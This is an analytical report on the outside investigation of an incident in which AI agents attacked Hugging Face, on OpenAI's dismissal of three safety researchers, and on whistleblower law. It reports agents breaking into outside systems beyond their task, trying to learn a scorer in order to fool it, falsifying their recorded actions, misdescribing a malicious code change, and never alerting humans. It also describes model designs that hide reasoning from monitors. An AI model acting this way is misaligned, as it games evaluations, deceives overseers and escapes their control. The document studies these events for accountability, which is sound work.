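OpenAI at first planned a single two-day visit. The investigators arrived on the evening of 29 July and received about 80 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and a partial reconstruction of the agents' message board, with about 150,000 entries. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full set of about 1.2 million board entries, which contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, because they did not know how OpenAI had selected the data or what was missing.

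OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August. They had listed in detail the data they would need to be sure of seeing everything relevant, but had also said they would go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting the rest of the data would take substantial extra time. During this visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had picked the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in.

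They then tested how complete the collection was by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three of those. With a sample of fifteen, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%, but even 48% would mean they were missing more than half of the activity.

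OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced six of the fifteen messages to their authors, which made the small sample less conclusive. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had missed, it estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for confirming a serious weakness in the data it had supplied and inviting the investigators back to fix it.

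On 15 and 16 August the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected with a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Some were already in the first set, so the combined total was about 1,300. The investigators repeated their test and concluded that these agents accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Parts of many transcripts were still missing, so they estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity.

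The third visit changed the findings considerably. The investigators discovered that agents had falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators had. They also learned that a word they had taken for the phase of a project was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Cotra told the New York Times, in a story reprinted in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, that the investigators' view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. They did not understand how the agents had organised themselves until the last day.

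OpenAI's defenders can fairly cite the extra visits as evidence of good faith. But a report based on the two days OpenAI originally planned would have missed the falsified records, and its authors could not have known how much else they were missing.

The investigators could not retrieve data from OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask the company for it. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. OpenAI assured them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they saw no sign of redaction. The test with random messages gave them some protection, since to hide an agent, the company would have had to remove the agent's messages as well as its transcript. But agents had also communicated elsewhere, and OpenAI copied the board only on 20 July, after agents had gained powers that could have let them delete entries. The investigators thought deletion unlikely but could not rule it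 out.

The outside investigators also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could put the model in a similar situation to see whether it would do the same again.

### Using AI to investigate AI

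The three investigators could not read all the material in six days. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process), so the investigators handed most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on that model.

The model often analyzed the evidence poorly. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, an agent under investigation had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. Greenblatt jokingly called the project a "slop-vestigation", and Wijk told the Times that the model was "very credulous".

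The investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they noticed no case of it. Using another company's model might have reduced that risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process its most closely guarded text. More time would have helped with ordinary mistakes, because people could have checked more of the work.

One of the report's best-known findings contradicted OpenAI's statement in July that the agents broke into Hugging Face for the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and that most wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They based this partly on an AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. The analysis detected an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and in solutions or other agents' transcripts in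 89. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and the solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely. Their correction is probably sound, since agents wrote about the scorer at length, but the exact proportions are uncertain.

The analysis used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. Under its standard policy, METR does not accept payment from developers for such assessments but can accept free credits. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit for the model from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the third.

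The distinction between credits and payment is reasonable. Nobody's salary depended on the credits, and the investigators spent them examining OpenAI's own incident. But few non-profits could have bought the same amount of computing for six days' work, so OpenAI controlled how thorough the analysis could be. It could have limited the investigation just by leaving the original speed limit in place.

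### Thirty quotations

At the outset, OpenAI agreed that METR and Redwood could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. Nearly everything they learned was non-public, so this gave OpenAI almost as much formal power as a right to block the report. It would have been hard to use that way, however, because OpenAI had publicly announced on 29 July that the two organisations would publish their terms and findings, and people would have noticed if the report had not appeared or had been nearly empty.

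The strictest rule limited quotation from chains of thought. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They put paraphrases in curly brackets and marked the parts they did not fully understand. They left out one passage that was not among the 30 because they were too unsure of its meaning to paraphrase it.

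Paraphrases are less useful as evidence than quotations because these agents wrote in clipped, ambiguous phrases, and anyone who turns them into full sentences has to decide what they meant. Readers who see only a paraphrase can't check whether the investigators made an agent sound more deliberate or more innocent than it was.

It is unclear what the limit protected. OpenAI quoted several raw passages in its own account, published the same day. One of them, about an agent considering work that would help a peer but not itself, appears to be the original of a passage that Wijk and colleagues had to paraphrase. Developers usually hide chains of thought to stop rivals from training models on them, but a rival could learn little from a hundred short extracts. Perhaps OpenAI worried that more text would reveal something about its training methods, or wanted to avoid a precedent for unlimited quotation.

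Other redactions covered how OpenAI had trained and used the main model, the length of the transcripts, and parts of several agents' names. The investigators replaced those parts of the names with the word "big", which suggests that the original wording revealed how much computation the agents could use. At the start of the report, they said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the text.

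These terms were more open than those of another OpenAI project in the same weeks. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood each sent a researcher to examine the company's monitoring of its agents but could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from their public summary.

OpenAI's comments covered more than secrets, and in response the investigators corrected errors and edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. A year earlier, METR had said that its conclusions and tone did not change after OpenAI reviewed the GPT-5 evaluation. Comments on tone can be fair, particularly from people who know the events better, and the investigators were free to reject them. But OpenAI received six versions of the report in three weeks, and only the last is public. For Anthropic's risk reports,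 METR had published both an earlier and a later review, so readers could see what had changed.

OpenAI drew on the two organisations' work to write its report but did not show them the report before publishing it. Checking the company's claims was also outside their scope. OpenAI could therefore take their findings into account in its version of events, while they had no chance to respond to that version.

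### The next invitation

In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they were "consciously aware" that other developers might never let outsiders examine a serious incident if they saw OpenAI suffer for its openness. They admitted that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and the negotiation of redactions.

METR had made a similar admission in its Frontier Risk Report, where it was mainly concerned about its own working relationships. The worry about deterring other developers is easier to defend, because deterring them would hurt the public as well as METR. As long as disclosure is voluntary, an investigator who makes it very damaging for developers may publish one harsh report and then get no more access. But if investigators soften their reports to encourage openness, the public learns less from each report, and developers may come to expect gentle treatment in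 return for access.

The three stood by their "substantive claims and conclusions", but only on the questions in scope, which OpenAI had agreed to. They pointed out that OpenAI had brought them into a live investigation, answered questions openly and shared more data when they asked. This cooperation supports their confidence in the evidence, but it doesn't show which judgement calls would have been different.

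The report was still unflattering. It described agents that knew the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, and it found no case in which an agent tried to alert a human. It also gave many reasons to doubt its own analysis. Any softening probably affected emphasis more than facts. Cotra was blunter in a personal post after publication, writing that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Such a judgment might not have belonged in the report anyway, since its title described only a brief investigation of what the agents had done.

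### METR's own proposal

On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR had published its view of how outsiders should investigate such incidents. It proposed that developers keep a systematic record of cases in which agents acted against the developers' intentions, and that independent researchers lead investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarised the access these researchers would need, most of which concerned causes, a subject OpenAI then excluded.

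| | METR's proposal | What OpenAI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model; GPT-5.6 Sol available for analysis |
| **Transcripts** | Complete transcripts, or environments for reconstructing the incident | About 285, then about 1,300 with small parts missing |
| **Staff** | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
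| **Training data** | Automated searches for similar behaviour; ideally, experiments that remove parts of the data | Origins in training out of scope |
| **Remedies** | Judge whether planned fixes would address the causes | Out of scope |
| **Time** | Weeks or months | Six days on site, four weeks from first visit to publication |

The searches of training data would have shown how often similar incidents had occurred during training. In the experiments, known as ablations, researchers train a model without certain material and see whether the behaviour disappears. Ablations are the most direct way to test an explanation such as OpenAI's theory about collaborative training, but they are expensive. METR listed them as an addition for especially thorough investigations.

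METR had also written that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner. The August report did establish such facts. It answered most of the questions about what the agents had done, though it describes those answers as preliminary. Allowing a first investigation does not mean OpenAI has met the rest of the proposal, and the main model is still a problem for any second investigation. A developer that locks a model away after an incident could keep a copy for investigators to run under strict isolation.

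### The comparison with air crashes

The New York Times reported that OpenAI had "dictated the terms", letting the researchers study the agents' logs only in its offices and only for a few days. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had invited the researchers in and supported publication of their report. OpenAI thought the collaboration set an important precedent and said it would use what it learned to better support future investigations. Wijk and colleagues had also called the exercise an "excellent precedent".

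Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of Redwood, which took part in the investigation, was one of its sharpest critics, telling the Times that it had covered only a small part of what happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". Shlegeris thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI had dealt with it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Platformer, noted that public evidence did not rule out agents having set up lasting copies of themselves inside OpenAI during those days, though Patel doubted that they had.

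OpenAI had some outside help in investigating that period. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings. But CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI, which is a different role from that of an investigator who reports to the public. The report also gave readers little raw material to judge for themselves. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticized the report for containing essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words.

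Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI contrasted the investigation with those of air crashes. Quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". After a plane crash, American investigators can demand evidence and testimony, and the airline must preserve the wreckage and records. Arnold and Llerena wanted Congress to create a similar body for serious AI incidents, which could work with outside experts such as METR.

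The National Transportation Safety Board's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* describes the model some people had in mind. The board is an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, determines the probable cause and recommends ways to prevent another. OpenAI's terms for the August investigation excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and the company's planned fixes, so the investigation could not do the main things people expect of an air-crash investigation.

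A legal power to investigate would also have removed the worry in the footnote, because the board does not need an airline to invite it back. On trade secrets, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, pointed out that safety specialists already get access to nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about intellectual property. Arnold and Llerena proposed legally protecting certain confidential information, setting clear conditions for opening an investigation, and limiting its scope to the incident itself. They accepted that the attack was less serious than a plane crash.

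A coalition of AI policy, safety and research leaders asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation with the help of outside auditors, as MacKenzie reported in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*.

After the report came out, Greenblatt wrote that there were no "good approaches" for understanding what large groups of AI agents are doing and why, Mother Jones reported. Legal powers would not have solved this technical problem. A federal investigator with a subpoena could have demanded the missing weeks of records, but would then have had even more text to read and would probably have needed an AI system to read it.

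## September and October 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was METR's technical contact at the company during the Hugging Face investigation. On 1 October, five weeks after the investigators published their report, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers replied that they had acted within the company's norms and that OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext.

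### The three researchers

Korbak, Wang and Balesni described their work in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies that they made public on 8 October. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI to study how well people can monitor a model's chain of thought. Balesni was a founding member of the evaluator Apollo Research and worked on the Hugging Face investigation while at OpenAI. Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute. At OpenAI she helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

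In 2025 Korbak and Balesni led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the chain of thought to monitor AI agents, because it gave a rare view of how the agents made decisions. Wang was a co-author. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote the paper, including Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed a petition for such a slowdown.

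### Reasoning that leaves no text

The three researchers worried about a change in how developers design models. A language model consists of many layers of calculation, and in the usual design each piece of text passes through all of them once before the model produces the next piece. A reasoning model writes down its intermediate steps and reads them back, so a long line of thought has to pass through text that people can read.

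*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future* (Kahn, 2026) describes an alternative called recurrent depth, or a looped Transformer. The model runs its work through the same block of layers several times before writing anything. Each pass through the loop can advance the reasoning, but it produces only numbers.

If a model has *L* layers and uses a block of *k* of them *r* times instead of once, the work passes through

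*L* + (*r* − 1)*k*

layers between one visible piece of text and the next. A model with 60 layers that uses a block of 20 of them four times would do 120 layers of calculation, twice as many as before, without writing any more text. (These figures are only an illustration.) This is the kind of hidden computation that METR had asked Anthropic about in 2025.

The technique is attractive because it uses less computing power. Kahn cited studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less. It can also protect a company's secrets by making a model harder to copy, since rivals have less written reasoning to train their own models on. Evaluators also have less written reasoning to examine, which makes the model harder for them to understand.

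### A proposal and an outside collaborator

In the summer of 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing models that could reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid that change. According to a Wall Street Journal article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Balesni then posted a link to the draft in an OpenAI chat channel with two dozen members, including Pachocki.

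By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning. Balesni said he circulated the draft among colleagues and discussed it with one of OpenAI's directors and a top manager. He also sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt.

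There was a good reason to involve outsiders: a company that gives up a cheaper method alone gives its competitors an advantage, so it will want them to make the same promise. But it is hard to discuss which designs to rule out without hinting at which ones a company is using. Even when a document has had every secret removed, readers may be able to infer what its author is worried about.

Greenblatt was also one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI staff had disagreed about how much the investigators should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president in charge of research and safety, wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from them, while Korbak warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

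### The story about Astra

On 1 September the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's forthcoming model, Astra, used recurrent depth. According to Gizmodo, Greenblatt wrote on X that this might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the story was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

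Pachocki called the reporting "confused" but did not deny that OpenAI had used the technique. He and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

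OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and disclosed that it was "less monitorable" than earlier models. Six days later, Senator Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked whether the company had assessed how the new design would affect oversight, and whether it had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood. His source for Astra's reduced monitorability was a public post by Korbak.

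The release does not show that recurrent depth caused the problem. Pachocki thought monitoring might become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and Korbak had been working on why it had already become harder in models like Astra. OpenAI responded to the general risk by monitoring everything Astra did, including its chain of thought, and by requiring an alignment evaluation before the company used the model widely. These measures are useful, but a monitor that reads the chain of thought can detect only what the model writes there.

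Both sides also said they wanted to avoid a race towards models that nobody could monitor. They may have disagreed about how firmly and how soon OpenAI should commit itself, but there is no public record of OpenAI refusing Balesni's proposal.

### The leak inquiry

Within weeks of the story, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Its security investigators questioned several employees, including the three researchers. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him.

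The investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The investigators found that some of the researchers had turned on disappearing messages, which are deleted automatically after a chosen time, in their chats with Greenblatt. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them.

OpenAI had other reasons to be nervous about security. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) noted that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a room where executives met. Nobody has linked the three researchers to that case, but it helps explain why OpenAI might have treated an ordinary-looking chat with an outsider as a serious threat.

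OpenAI seems to have suspected that the researchers gave Greenblatt secrets about the design of its models and that he passed them to The Information. The three said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak presumably meant without authorisation, since his job was to help METR understand an incident that OpenAI had not fully described in public. Greenblatt denied being the source of any confidential information in the article, telling the Journal that he took confidentiality seriously and never shared such information with reporters.

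If Greenblatt's denial is true, he did not leak to the press, but someone may still have told him more than OpenAI allowed. That could have broken OpenAI's rules even if he told nobody. OpenAI has not publicly accused any of the three researchers of being The Information's source. The researchers denied it in their letter and pointed out that the article had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. This is a reasonable argument that they had no motive to leak, although some people who favoured limits might have thought publicity would help.

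### The letter and OpenAI's replies

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three people "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* reported that the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates models. OpenAI also said from the start that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with that organisation, and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns.

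The four-page letter recommended that OpenAI keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and outsiders. Korbak and colleagues feared that the company would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what evaluators could see. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the news of the dismissals, Altman had publicly promised evaluators access similar to that of employees.

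They also complained about rumours inside OpenAI, including one about a "shared board-level memo". They said OpenAI had never raised this with them and that they believed it rested on a mistaken assumption. Neither side has publicly explained what the memo was or who had supposedly shared it.

OpenAI received the letter before it became public. On Wednesday 7 October, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, according to an NPR story that KJZZ republished as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI told NPR that the three researchers had violated its policies more than once.

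In a public statement on 9 October, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It said it generally kept employment matters private and did not think a public argument would help. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct. According to UA.News' *Fired OpenAI researchers deny data mishandling*, OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's question about which policies the researchers had violated.

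The letter did not mention the inspection of phones, Signal and disappearing messages, which became public only through the Journal's later report. OpenAI may have meant these when it referred to a breach beyond the letter, or it may have meant something still secret. Either way, anyone who judged the case from the letter alone lacked facts that mattered to OpenAI's side.

### Korbak and the messages to METR

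Both sides agree that OpenAI chose Korbak to work with METR and that he used Signal to talk to Greenblatt, who was then working for METR. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal. Korbak hasn't claimed otherwise, but he considers disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

OpenAI and Korbak disagree about whether he did anything that justified dismissal. Korbak wrote on 8 October that OpenAI had told him verbally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, with "no details on what I said or did or when". He later told the Journal that the company had said he breached its trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He and Balesni also said that OpenAI's leaders had cited the disappearing messages. A spokeswoman replied that the use of Signal was not the only reason.

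Korbak's accounts are consistent if OpenAI objected to the channel and never identified a message. He could then have broken a rule without anyone telling him which secret he had supposedly revealed. Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents.

The public hasn't seen any of the messages, OpenAI's instructions to Korbak about METR, or the policy on messaging apps as it stood in August. OpenAI hasn't said whether it had evidence that Korbak disclosed something he shouldn't have. METR knows what its staff and contractors received, but it declined to comment to NPR.

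### Balesni and the proposal

Balesni's dispute with OpenAI is mainly about what he was allowed to share. OpenAI does not appear to contest that he was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable, or that senior people knew about it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that he consulted his managers throughout and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He was in touch with board members and top executives and understood that senior colleagues supported the project.

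He said that OpenAI told him in his final call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to mean that the company thought he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. He invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing and predicted that it would not, "because our firing was pretextual".

Balesni says he had authorisation, but the public does not know who gave it, whether it was in writing or what limits it had. Permission to discuss a proposal with someone might not cover sending the text, answering a question about why the proposal matters now, or continuing the conversation on a private phone. Neither side has published the version that Greenblatt received. It would be good evidence, since experts could compare it with what was public in August and judge whether it revealed anything more.

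Balesni said publicly that he thought OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, the Associated Press (2026) reported. He sounded less certain after the Journal's article appeared. In a post quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, he wrote that part of him hoped it had been only "a badly executed investigation" combined with paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer.

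### Wang and the executive's email

Wang said OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for a different reason, repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her access so that she could help with recruiting, and that nearly a year earlier she had asked the IT department to remove it. According to her, IT did not do so, and she could not remove it herself.

Her email program showed both accounts in one inbox without distinguishing them. In September she opened a sensitive message meant for the executive. She said she opened it by accident, told the executive within minutes, asked IT again to end her access, and didn't share the contents.

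OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem, which makes the reason the company gave Wang harder to understand. OpenAI might have objected to how often she opened the executive's messages, which ones she opened, or what she did afterwards, but it hasn't said. Its early statement to the Journal, quoted by thezvi, had referred to policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information.

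Server records could probably settle some of this. They might show how many of the executive's messages Wang opened and when, and IT should have a record of her requests. OpenAI has published no such evidence, and it would have to be careful about the executive's privacy. The public also doesn't know what the message contained or whether the investigators found anything relevant on her phone.

Wang's case supports OpenAI's claim that the conduct went beyond dealings with an evaluator. But if her offence involved email and her colleagues' involved Signal, the reported facts do not explain why OpenAI dismissed all three at the same hour. A single inquiry may have uncovered separate problems, or OpenAI may believe that the three acted together, though it has not publicly alleged that.

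### Clear rules or a pretext

The best evidence for OpenAI's reading is that Korbak and Balesni used Signal, which the company had not approved, with disappearing messages to communicate with an outsider it suspected of leaking. Some of the messages no longer existed, so OpenAI could not check what the two had said. Deleting messages does protect secrets if someone steals a phone, as Korbak suggested, but a company can reasonably want its own copy of what staff tell an evaluator.

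Public criticism alone can't explain the dismissals. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing, and Korbak had written on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI also had little to gain from dismissing three well-known safety researchers while Congress and the press were watching it closely. On 30 September the Washington Post reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety practices at OpenAI and Anthropic.

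But the three researchers were more important than most critics. Between them, they had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, the agreement to preserve readable reasoning and the campaign for pacing, all of which could have slowed OpenAI down or embarrassed it. OpenAI dismissed them together and, they say, gave them nothing in writing. thezvi reported that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of OpenAI's record. Leopold Aschenbrenner had also said that, after he took security concerns to the board, OpenAI dismissed him over a document he had shared outside the company.

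OpenAI's silence is weak evidence of whether its reason was good or bad. A company with a bad reason would want to hide it, but one with a good reason might also stay silent to protect an employee's privacy, a trade secret or its position in a possible lawsuit. OpenAI's agreement with the letter's recommendations is also weak evidence, since, as thezvi pointed out, it would have said it supported them whether or not it meant it.

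Whether the rules were clear matters more. OpenAI says they were, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". OpenAI could do a lot to resolve this, without discussing any individual, by publishing the rules on messaging apps and contact with evaluators that were in force in August. If those rules plainly forbade what Korbak did, his defence would be much weaker. It would be hard to call the policies clear if they did not cover it, or if managers knew that staff used Signal with outsiders and did nothing.

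The public evidence makes it likely that Korbak and Balesni used a channel without approval. It doesn't show that either of them revealed a secret, or that OpenAI dismissed them because of their views. A third explanation would fit much of what is known. OpenAI may have sincerely suspected a leak, been unable to rule it out because the messages were gone, and no longer trusted people with close ties to the suspect. If so, it may have punished people who had done nothing seriously wrong. OpenAI claims that its findings went beyond suspicion, but only OpenAI can produce the evidence.

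### What an employee may tell an evaluator

Whatever the three researchers did, their work required decisions that no contract between a developer and an evaluator can fully settle in advance. A contract can specify the subjects of an investigation, but an employee then has to answer the evaluator's questions, often quickly and without a lawyer present.

Suppose an evaluator asks a developer's employee why an agent reached a conclusion when its chain of thought contains no steps leading to it. The cause might be a fault in the records, which the employee can explain freely. But if the model did some of its reasoning in a loop, a full answer would reveal its architecture. The employee could decline to answer, but refusing can also reveal information.

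The employee could also ask a manager. That is the safest option for the employee, but it takes time, and the Hugging Face investigators had only six days on site. They relied on conversations with OpenAI researchers to understand what they were reading, and a helpful answer can easily touch on a subject outside the agreed scope. One researcher, for example, told them about OpenAI's training of agents to collaborate, although the effects of training were out of scope. There is no sign that this remark had anything to do with the dismissals.

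By the end of August, Greenblatt had discussed a policy proposal with Balesni, investigated an incident with Korbak's help and become one of the best-informed outside critics of OpenAI's model designs. Permission to speak to him in one role did not necessarily cover the others, but a single chat could easily move from a transcript to the proposal and then to Astra, particularly between people who had known each other's work for years.

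Messages on a company's own Slack leave a record that can protect an employee against a false accusation, but managers may be able to read them. An employee who thinks managers are misleading an evaluator would want a more private channel, which is why METR valued private conversations with Anthropic's staff in 2025. If a developer can later ask to see employees' phones, even a private app offers limited protection, and evaluators have to assume that the company may eventually read what its staff told them.

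Anthropic chose a simpler rule for the METR staff it agreed to embed in October. Employees should share information with them except in certain categories, including model architectures, which Anthropic considered too likely to leak. Employees can follow such a rule without asking permission every time. Its drawback is that it excludes architecture, which people needed to understand to judge how far they could rely on Astra's chain of thought. An evaluator could still ask the company a narrow question about hidden computation, but an authorised person would have to answer it.

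### Fear among the staff who remained

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". thezvi quoted two other former OpenAI employees. Pamela Mishkin called the dismissals a clear effort to undermine the companies' safety commitments and said they would discourage dissent. Girish Sastry accused OpenAI of relying on vague explanations until people forgot.

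These accounts are weak evidence of how widespread the fear was. They come second-hand from people in dispute with the company or critical of it, and no survey has measured how many employees changed their behaviour. Current staff stayed quiet in public, which could mean that they were afraid, believed OpenAI, or didn't know enough to comment. OpenAI said many of its researchers were already working productively with outside safety organisations.

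Still, even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three, the dismissals are likely to make some employees tell evaluators less. Employees heard that colleagues had lost their jobs over how they handled information, in at least one case involving contact with an evaluator, but did not learn exactly what was prohibited. A cautious person would respond by withholding some information they were allowed to share. OpenAI promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but employees who don't know what the three did can't tell whether their own mistakes would qualify.

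The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations, and Korbak later called on all developers to do the same. The request was modest and would also help OpenAI, since clear rules make real breaches easier to prove. The rules would have to cover approved channels and subjects, and name someone who can quickly answer employees' questions. thezvi thought a key early test would be whether OpenAI produced good rules. In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI answered the points about evaluators and monitoring in some detail but did not promise rules for its staff.

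Politicians had taken up the case as soon as it became public. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, said OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers" and that he would demand transparency, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October, in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company. No lawsuit over the dismissals appears to have become public by early December.

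The researchers feared that OpenAI would abandon METR, but it did not. METR has since hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators suspected, and OpenAI still agreed to a new assessment by METR in November. But OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview, and other employees who know something the evaluators should hear still have to work out whether it is safe to approach them.

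## What the law protects when staff share information with evaluators

An American employee who gives a private evaluator confidential safety information without the company's permission has almost no legal protection. Whistleblower laws protect reports to particular recipients, and none of the relevant American laws lists private evaluators. European law doesn't list them either, although it lets a company appoint an outside body to receive reports on its behalf. This affects anyone an evaluator interviews, as well as people in the position of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

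### Dismissal at will

OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and employment in California is normally "at will". This means an employer can dismiss someone for any reason or none, unless a contract or law forbids it. An employee challenging a dismissal would therefore have to show that the company acted for a reason the law prohibits, not just that it acted unfairly.

An employee who has permission to talk to an evaluator and stays within it has not broken a duty of confidentiality, so the company has no good ground to sue. But an at-will employer could still dismiss the employee because it disliked what the evaluator learned. The employee could argue that the dismissal violated a fundamental public policy, which California's courts accept as a ground for a claim. It is untested whether candour with an AI evaluator would qualify.

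California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a law or regulation. It covers reports to a government or law-enforcement agency, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not reports to a private evaluator. The section also does not stop employers from acting against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. Read broadly, this exception could remove much of the protection for AI staff, whose evidence often consists of trade secrets.

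### California's rules for AI staff

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It forbids developers to retaliate against certain employees for certain reports, or to prevent those reports by contract. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which sets three conditions:

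- **Who reports:** an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
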